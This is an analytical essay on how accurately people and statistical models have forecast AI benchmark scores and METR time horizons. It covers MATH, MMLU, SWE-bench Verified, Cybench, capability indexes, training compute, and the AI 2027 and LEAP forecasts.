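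A shortage of past data explains more, at least for MATH in 2021. Researchers had published results for only a couple of models, and the benchmark's creators had written that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size". That evidence made a low median reasonable but didn't justify near-certainty, especially since scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. But if missing data were the main problem, forecasts should have been better for benchmarks with more data. In 2022, MMLU had a longer run of results than MATH, yet Hypermind's error on MMLU was more than twice as large.

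New training methods account for much of the first year's forecast error. On MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, only 3 points above the forecast for the following June. Chinchilla then scored 67.5% with a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because DeepMind had trained it on far more text. That change accounts for most of the 10-point miss. Minerva combined several changes. The largest one Steinhardt could quantify, generating many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer, added almost 17 points. Without it, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still far above the forecast, so no single change explains the MATH result.

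These methods were hard to foresee in 2021, but improvements to them were easier to predict. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated that a serious attempt would gain about 21 points in a year. The actual gain was 19. He was partly lucky, because he had forgotten that later models would train on more data, and the improvement he expected to help most, a better way of choosing among solutions, didn't count towards the official result. Researchers did find one, worth about 10 points, but they had used data that the rules excluded. New methods also explain little of Hypermind's forecasting error on MMLU in 2023, since Steinhardt attributes GPT-4's score mainly to a larger model and more training.

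The remaining explanation is that forecasters had learned caution on other subjects. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) argues that expecting slow change is a good habit for short-term questions and that "predict no change" does well "until it doesn't". If superforecasters had this habit, they should have predicted less change than the experts on every subject and been more accurate wherever little changed. In the published figures, they gave lower probabilities than the experts on all four AI questions, which made them less accurate. They were also less optimistic about carbon capture and the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which made them more accurate. Six questions are too few to settle the matter, but the direction of the results on all six fits this explanation.

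Discussion could also make forecasts more cautious. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's forecasts about human extinction. But the experts' forecasts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run started well above the superforecasters' and fell after the two groups talked. Both groups ended up expecting roughly $100 million to $180 million in 2030. Comments under Cotra's article reproduce participants' arguments for low forecasts, including that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that current rates of increase couldn't last. Cotra expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025.

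## A survey and a statistical model that forecast the same 2025 benchmarks

The 2021 forecasters had very few past scores to work from. By late 2024 there were many more, and within three months two groups used them to forecast scores on the same benchmarks about a year later. One group was the 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey, and the other was four researchers who fitted curves to the scores of past models. On two of the three benchmarks they shared, the groups' forecasts were within four points of each other and missed in the same direction.

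### The survey

AI Digest ran its survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and asked respondents to forecast the best score on each benchmark by December 31, 2025. It recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected them later.

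| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench has seven machine-learning problems. A model scores 0 for returning the starting code and 1 for matching an expert's reference solution. Human experts given eight hours per problem had a median score of 0.66 and a 90th-percentile score of 1.22. The forecast of 1.1 nearly matched the outcome, but this slightly overstates its accuracy, because the outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better.

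A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, many said the tasks looked hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others thought companies wouldn't publish high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified (which tests whether a fix passes the tests, not whether a project's maintainers would accept it), respondents argued that companies were training hard for the benchmark and that scores were on the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks those arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that scores didn't end up closer to 90%. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, who came 10th out of 413, also overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that it was his worst question.

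Forecasters disagreed about what made OSWorld hard. A model can do much of it without looking at the screen, but few people knew that then. Pessimists thought the tasks depended on understanding images, where language models were weak, while optimists saw a series of engineering problems that effort would solve.

The FrontierMath forecast was the most accurate of the five, partly by accident. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on it. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median fell between the two and matched the actual score.

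Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and about 130 to 150 people gave usable ones for each benchmark. The share of these intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 81% across the five benchmarks. They were much better calibrated than the 2021 crowd's forecasts on language benchmarks. However, the average covers only five outcomes from one year, and the OSWorld share may have been calculated before Epoch AI corrected that benchmark's result.

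Forecasts on the survey's other questions were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. On whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings, the median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. That score depends on a judgment call about the chemical, biological and nuclear question, which the organisers had expected in May 2025 to leave unresolved because OpenAI had changed how it defined that category (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

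### Six routes from past models to a future score

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in February 2025. They started from a model's release date and the logarithm of its training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Companies often train a small model on more text than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. To make models comparable, the team replaced each model's actual training computation with the least that would have reached the same quality, according to published scaling laws.

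The simplest approach goes straight from one of these inputs, *x*, to the benchmark score, *y*:

$$y = \sigma(ax + b)$$

Here σ is the logistic curve described earlier, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the data. The team fitted this curve only to record-setting models, meaning those that no earlier model (or none with less computation) had beaten.

The alternative is to forecast a general measure of capability, *z*, and then work out the benchmark score from that:

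$$z = cx + d$$
$$y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

The team tried two such measures. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. A model's rating rises when it wins, and it rises more if the opponent is highly rated. The other was the first principal component, or PC-1, which is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. In earlier work by other researchers, one such component accounted for about 80% of that variation. Each of the two inputs could be used directly, through Elo or through PC-1, which gave six routes.

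To illustrate the two steps with invented slopes, suppose the best Elo rating rises by 80 points a year and every 80 points adds 1 logit to the benchmark score. OpenAI's o1 solved 34% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple scaffold, which is a logit of −0.65. A year later, the best model would have a logit of 0.35, or a score of 59%.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$y = \sigma(ecx + ed + f)$$

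The forecast is still an S-curve in *x*, but the extra step changes which data determine its slope. A new benchmark may have only two or three record-setting models, too few to fit a curve with any confidence. The two-step method can use every tested model to estimate how the rating relates to the score, and a separate, longer history to estimate how fast ratings rise.

### The backtest on 38 models

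To compare the routes, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, none of them the ones they wanted to forecast. They put the models in order of release and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the oldest two and forecast the third, and so on. These were the typical errors (root mean square) for record-setting models, in percentage points:

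| Route | From computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best results came from using release date. The team guesses that date is a proxy for everything that improves over time, including training methods, which computation does not capture. PC-1 did slightly better than Elo, but the team used the route from date through Elo for its actual forecasts because almost every leading model had an Elo rating and many lacked the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires.

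The backtest only weakly supports a forecast nearly a year ahead. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, and each contained few record-setting models. The underlying scores also have problems. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1% on the hardest MATH problems, while Llama 3.1 70B, with a slightly lower Elo rating, scored 31%. The most likely explanation is that the leaderboard's software failed to read Qwen's answers. With so few models and these scoring problems, the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 doesn't mean much.

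### What the model forecast for January 2026

The team made two sets of forecasts. For *low elicitation* they used only scores from their own scaffold, which gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and at most 50 messages. They ran 17 models this way. For *high elicitation* they added the best scores from public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
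|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

(The paper's introduction gives 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified, so the high forecast was too high by either 4 or 6 points. The team made no forecast for OSWorld.)

The last column is a fair test only of the high-elicitation forecasts. Testing the 54% forecast would require running the same bare scaffold on the best models of January 2026, so the 27-point gap between that forecast and the last column doesn't measure the method's error.

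On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the statistical model and the survey gave similar forecasts. Their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because both started from much the same published scores. On RE-Bench the survey was far more accurate. Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight models, from METR, which had put little effort into eliciting the models' best performance. Their best score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.51, whereas the survey's materials gave 0.61 for the same model, from the best of 128 half-hour attempts. Some respondents also expected companies to train models on problems of this kind, where each attempt gets quick feedback, and a curve fitted to eight older models couldn't reflect that.

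The team expected a RE-Bench score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score a year before the central date, at least on the five problems scored. The outcome falls inside the interval, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the interval spans almost eight years.

The team had warned that their forecasts might be too low. Most of their data came from models that had improved through more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. OpenAI's o1 had just shown that further training in step-by-step reasoning could improve performance a lot. Results on Cybench and RE-Bench were indeed higher than forecast, but results on SWE-bench Verified were lower.

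### Where the forecast starts

A forecast of no change from o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified would have missed by 9.2 points. The survey median missed by 7.1 points and the statistical model from Pimpale and colleagues by about 6, so on these figures both were two or three points closer than assuming no change.

But Binksmith and colleagues dispute the starting score of 71.7%. They say it was the best of five attempts per problem, while the survey's rules allow only one, because a working programmer can't consult the hidden tests to see which of five fixes is right. The record under those rules was 62%. Predicting no change from 62% would have missed by 18.9 points, much more than either forecast did.

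The choice of starting score also affects whether 2025 looks like a slow year for AI coding, and most of the apparent shortfall comes from counting o3's early score. AI Futures Project calls progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow". Its *AI 2027* scenario started from 72%, which includes that score, and forecast 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the scenario missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5. Without o3's early score, the starting point is 62%. The rise from there to 74.5% is about 0.6 logits, not far short of the 0.8 that the scenario expected between 72% and 85%.

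Cybench has the opposite problem. The survey told respondents that the record was 35%, but the organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with o1. The respondents' forecast of 62% implies a gain of 1.1 logits, or 27 percentage points, from 35%. The next table applies that gain to each possible starting score, both in logits (along an S-curve) and in percentage points (along a straight line). The lowest starting score for each benchmark is that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold.

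| Benchmark and starting score | S-curve (+1.1 logits) | Straight line (+27 points) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 33% (simple scaffold) | 60% | 60% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 55% (survey's original figure) | 79% | 82% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 62% (one attempt) | 83% | 89% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 71.7% (o3, five attempts) | 88% | 99% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, 20% (simple scaffold) | 43% | 47% | 82% |
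| Cybench, 35% (survey's figure) | 62% | 62% | 82% |
| Cybench, 45% (o1) | 71% | 72% | 82% |

Switching from an S-curve to a straight line usually moves the forecast by six points or less, and by 11 at the top of the range. Changing the starting score moves it by as much as 28 points on the S-curve and 39 on the straight line, even if forecasters' views of how fast AI is improving stay the same. With the correct starting score, the crowd's forecast for Cybench would have missed by about 11 points instead of 20.

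Elicitation accounts for the largest gaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, a difference of 1.2 logits. The record rose by only about 1 logit in 2025, from 62% to 80.9%. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models would reach 90% in March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low. On Cybench, their two forecasts differed by only 11 points, which they suggest is because few people had yet tried hard to raise Cybench scores, so even the "high" data involved little elicitation. If so, part of the later jump to 82% came from greater elicitation effort.

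The starting score and the outcome sometimes come from different tests. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. On FrontierMath, the starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own run of o3, but the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

Outdated starting figures don't explain all of the forecast error. The survey's revenue figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, and the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far short of $30.4 billion, so they underestimated growth.

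The same questions were on Metaculus, where only 8 to 12 people forecast each one. Their forecasts were 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 70.3% for Cybench and 70.8% for OSWorld, and the last two were closer to the actual results than the survey's. Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts, so they may well have used more recent information than the survey's respondents had.

### Combining benchmarks into one index

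A single benchmark gives a forecaster only a short useful history, between the flat ends of its S-curve. A capability index tries to get around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if scores from other models connect their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set one easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its α to 1. On that scale GPT-4 is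 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That rate can be turned into a benchmark forecast. For example, on an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2.5 and an α of 2, GPT-5 would score 57%. A year later, the best model would be at 3.2 and score 80%.

This depends on the growth rate holding, and it seems not to have. When the team let the rate change once, the best fit was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. One year after GPT-5, the slower rate gives a score of 73% on the imaginary test and the faster rate gives 84%. This fit alone isn't conclusive evidence of acceleration, since the same procedure wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that growth in METR's time horizons also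 sped up by 40% in 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models.

Ho and colleagues also checked what their method would have forecast in September 2024, just before o1, and found that its forecasts for the next year would have been slightly low. They chose that date as the hardest case, so a slight miss is a fairly good result. A similar speedup may have happened again. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, represented at least half a year of normal progress in two months, and asks whether this was a single jump or a faster trend.

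An index also averages away differences that matter to anyone forecasting a particular kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability score would predict, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. The reverse was true on a test of locating places from photographs. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which a second component, which its author called "Claudiness", distinguished models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. They also warn that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and that many of the scores come from different scaffolds. Because the scaffolds differ, the elicitation problem remains across the index's 38 benchmarks.

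Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version on a different scale. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on that scale in November 2025, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI has since rebuilt the calculation as a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

### Training computation as a predictor

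Many forecasts of AI progress start from computation, because spending on chips is easier to project than research ideas. Ho and colleagues relate it to capability with

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *F* is the computation used in training and *b* is the quality of the training methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among record-setting models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth of the computation to reach the same capability. The three families give anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, so the 6 is a loose central estimate.

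On these figures, better methods accounted for 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year, a little over half. That helps explain why release date predicted performance better than computation did in most of Pimpale and colleagues' tests.

The calculation also requires figures for how much computation companies used, which most no longer publish. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that outsiders' estimates had been too high. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A commenter there points out that, because the statement covers only "most"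 models, the largest may have used more. An earlier hint came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model.

How much this damages a forecast depends on the pattern of the error. If public estimates were always too high by the same factor, the fitted value of *b* would offset the error, and a forecast that extends the trend would not change. If the estimates were right in 2023 and five times too high by 2026, the forecaster would attribute to chips gains that came from better methods. A factor of five corresponds to 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, about six months of progress. If the overestimate doubled every year, the true gain in efficiency would be twelvefold a year instead of sixfold. A forecaster who expected tightening chip supplies to slow progress would then predict too large a slowdown.

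Pimpale and colleagues' published forecasts avoid this problem because they used release dates. Their backtest on computation mostly avoids it too, because it used models whose developers had published each model's size and amount of training text.

Better accounting wouldn't rescue computation completely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Lower is better, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it good for forecasting how strong a model will be straight after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on a capability index:

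| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but their scores differed by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss but scored below both reasoning models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. A forecaster in mid-2024 who knew the exact pretraining compute of every future model would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Release date is no better at explaining why o3 was stronger, but using it doesn't require the forecaster to assume a wrong explanation. A trend based on release dates also reflects a new training method as soon as a few models have used it.

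## Extrapolating the length of software tasks that models can complete

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, though models usually finish them several times faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the trend in this measure flawed but the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

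METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals are paid to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and that a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR couldn't get a valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used a length supplied by an expert instead.

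METR then runs each model six times on every task and has people check suspicious runs for cheating. For each model, it fits a logistic curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. α measures how capable the model is, and β is how much the logit of *p* falls each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂ *t* = α/β. At 80% success the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter.

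For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. The first is 5.5 times the second, or about 2.5 doublings, which gives a β of about 0.57. The rest of the curve follows from that:

| Length of task for a human | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
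| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

These are averages over many tasks, so GPT-5's chance of success on a particular two-hour task could be far from 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The published figures are therefore of little use to anyone who needs a model to succeed almost every time.

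### Fitting the doubling time

To get a trend, METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. If *H*₀ is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time, the horizon after time *t* is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

In March 2025 METR put the doubling time at about seven months for models released since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, repeats the estimate with a larger set of tasks:

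| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks | Growth per year at the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The first row hardly could have changed much, since METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023 and reused their old estimates.)

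The faster recent trend came mainly from changing the tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper, even though the models were the same. METR considers the new tasks an improvement and thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But a forecaster who had extended METR's published trend would have changed their forecast in January without any news about AI.

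### A year of growth from Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. A year of growth from there would give about 16 hours if horizons double every seven months (a factor of 2^(12/7), or 3.3) and about 39 hours if they double every four months (a factor of 2³, or 8).

The starting figure is also uncertain. METR raised it to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. Eightfold growth from that interval gives 23 to 97 hours, a wider range than the two doubling times give. Some of this error would cancel if METR measured the later models on the same tasks, because tasks that overstate one model's ability would probably overstate the next model's too.

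METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours and the figure is a 50% horizon, the extrapolation using a four-month doubling time was almost exactly right, while the one using seven months gave less than half the actual task length.

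That match is partly luck, because the outcome is a round number from a new set of tasks. The trend also gave an accurate forecast only if forecasters chose the right part of it. The 89-day doubling time, from models released since 2024, would have given 84 hours, about twice the outcome. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) give the original doubling time as four months, but METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven, so this later coverage makes the choice look easier than it was.

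*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly. The doubling time was 3.6 months in November, which suggests that the slowdown hadn't happened yet, though the forecast extends through 2027.

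### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15, and her 80th about 40. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and that she went higher in case the recent, faster pace was real. Her median implies that the horizon doubles about every 5.7 months.

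By March 5, Cotra thought her forecast for the end of the year was much too low. METR, which she had joined by then, had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she put more weight on the individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

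The November figure of 40 hours, a working week, is well above Cotra's January median and about at her 80th percentile. Her January forecast was therefore too low, but she had allowed for this outcome. Her March guess now looks too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. However, she had in mind the kind of tasks METR was using in March, and the November set includes more open-ended ones, so her guess and the November figure aren't strictly comparable.

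In August Cotra went back to ten other predictions from January, in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). She had chosen an easier task in each of five areas, which she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She graded them with help from two AI models:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | By mid-August | Harder task (20%) | By mid-August |
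|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent game, such as a ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
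| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of December. By mid-August, three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones were done, which fits her estimate that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count depends on some generous decisions. For example, AI had found proofs worthy of good journals, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't yet explain them well enough to write the paper. She also points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI too. Progress was least clear in organising an event, where other people's replies matter.

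### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

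The record rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview set the new record, which exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two medians with more than seven months left.

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours closely matches the old trend. Starting from 1.5 hours on April 20, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours on December 31, and a four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours. At the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons, 3.4 hours at 80% corresponds to about 19 hours at 50%. The experts' forecast was therefore closer to Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours than it first appears. By the same conversion, a working week at 50% would be about 7 hours at 80%, twice what the experts expected.

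The panel's longer forecasts look odder. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert chose 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts as a group therefore expected horizons to double in about seven months during 2026, but then only about once every three years, rising from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030. Nothing in METR's data up to then pointed to such a large and abrupt slowdown, though the experts may have had reasons to expect one.

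Forecasts in an earlier LEAP survey were more clearly wrong about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 33% predicted for 2030 soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

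However, a reader pointed out that the set then in use had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points. The forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. The top four earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts were right to expect improvement, and their forecast missed by 19 points. A forecast of no change would have been 7% and missed by 26 points.

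### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop, in April 2025. In early 2026 it graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging within categories first gives 58% to 66%, while averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%. The direct average is higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted.

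The 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model behind the graph. The second comparison is a reasonable test of the model, but the public forecast was the graph that readers saw in April 2025. One of tdo's readers noted in August 2025 that the graph showed four hours at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

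OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

The central path also forecasts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. AI Futures Project adds that its newer model, set to the scenario's speed, gives a horizon of about a year. Going from the 3 hours 6 minutes measured in May to 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings in under eight months. Even the fast recent trend would produce only about two. The path was almost exactly on pace for 2025 but looks likely to be far too high for 2026, because each doubling on it comes sooner than the last.

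AI Futures Project has nonetheless shifted its forecasts towards faster progress. In April 2026 its two main forecasters both cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Daniel Kokotajlo to 4 months and Eli Lifland to 4.5.

There is some evidence that progress has sped up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's contribution to research is now probably the main reason. Much of the supporting evidence is secret. METR's time horizons don't show the same change. Their doubling time of 3.6 months in late 2026 is the same as the 109 days estimated from the original tasks for models released since 2024.

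### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as ones it passes. By 2026 it had too few hard tasks. METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer.

The confidence intervals became very wide as a result. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Understanding AI reports that when Opus 4.6's estimate came out in February, METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." From these intervals alone, nobody could be sure that Mythos had a longer horizon than Opus 4.6.

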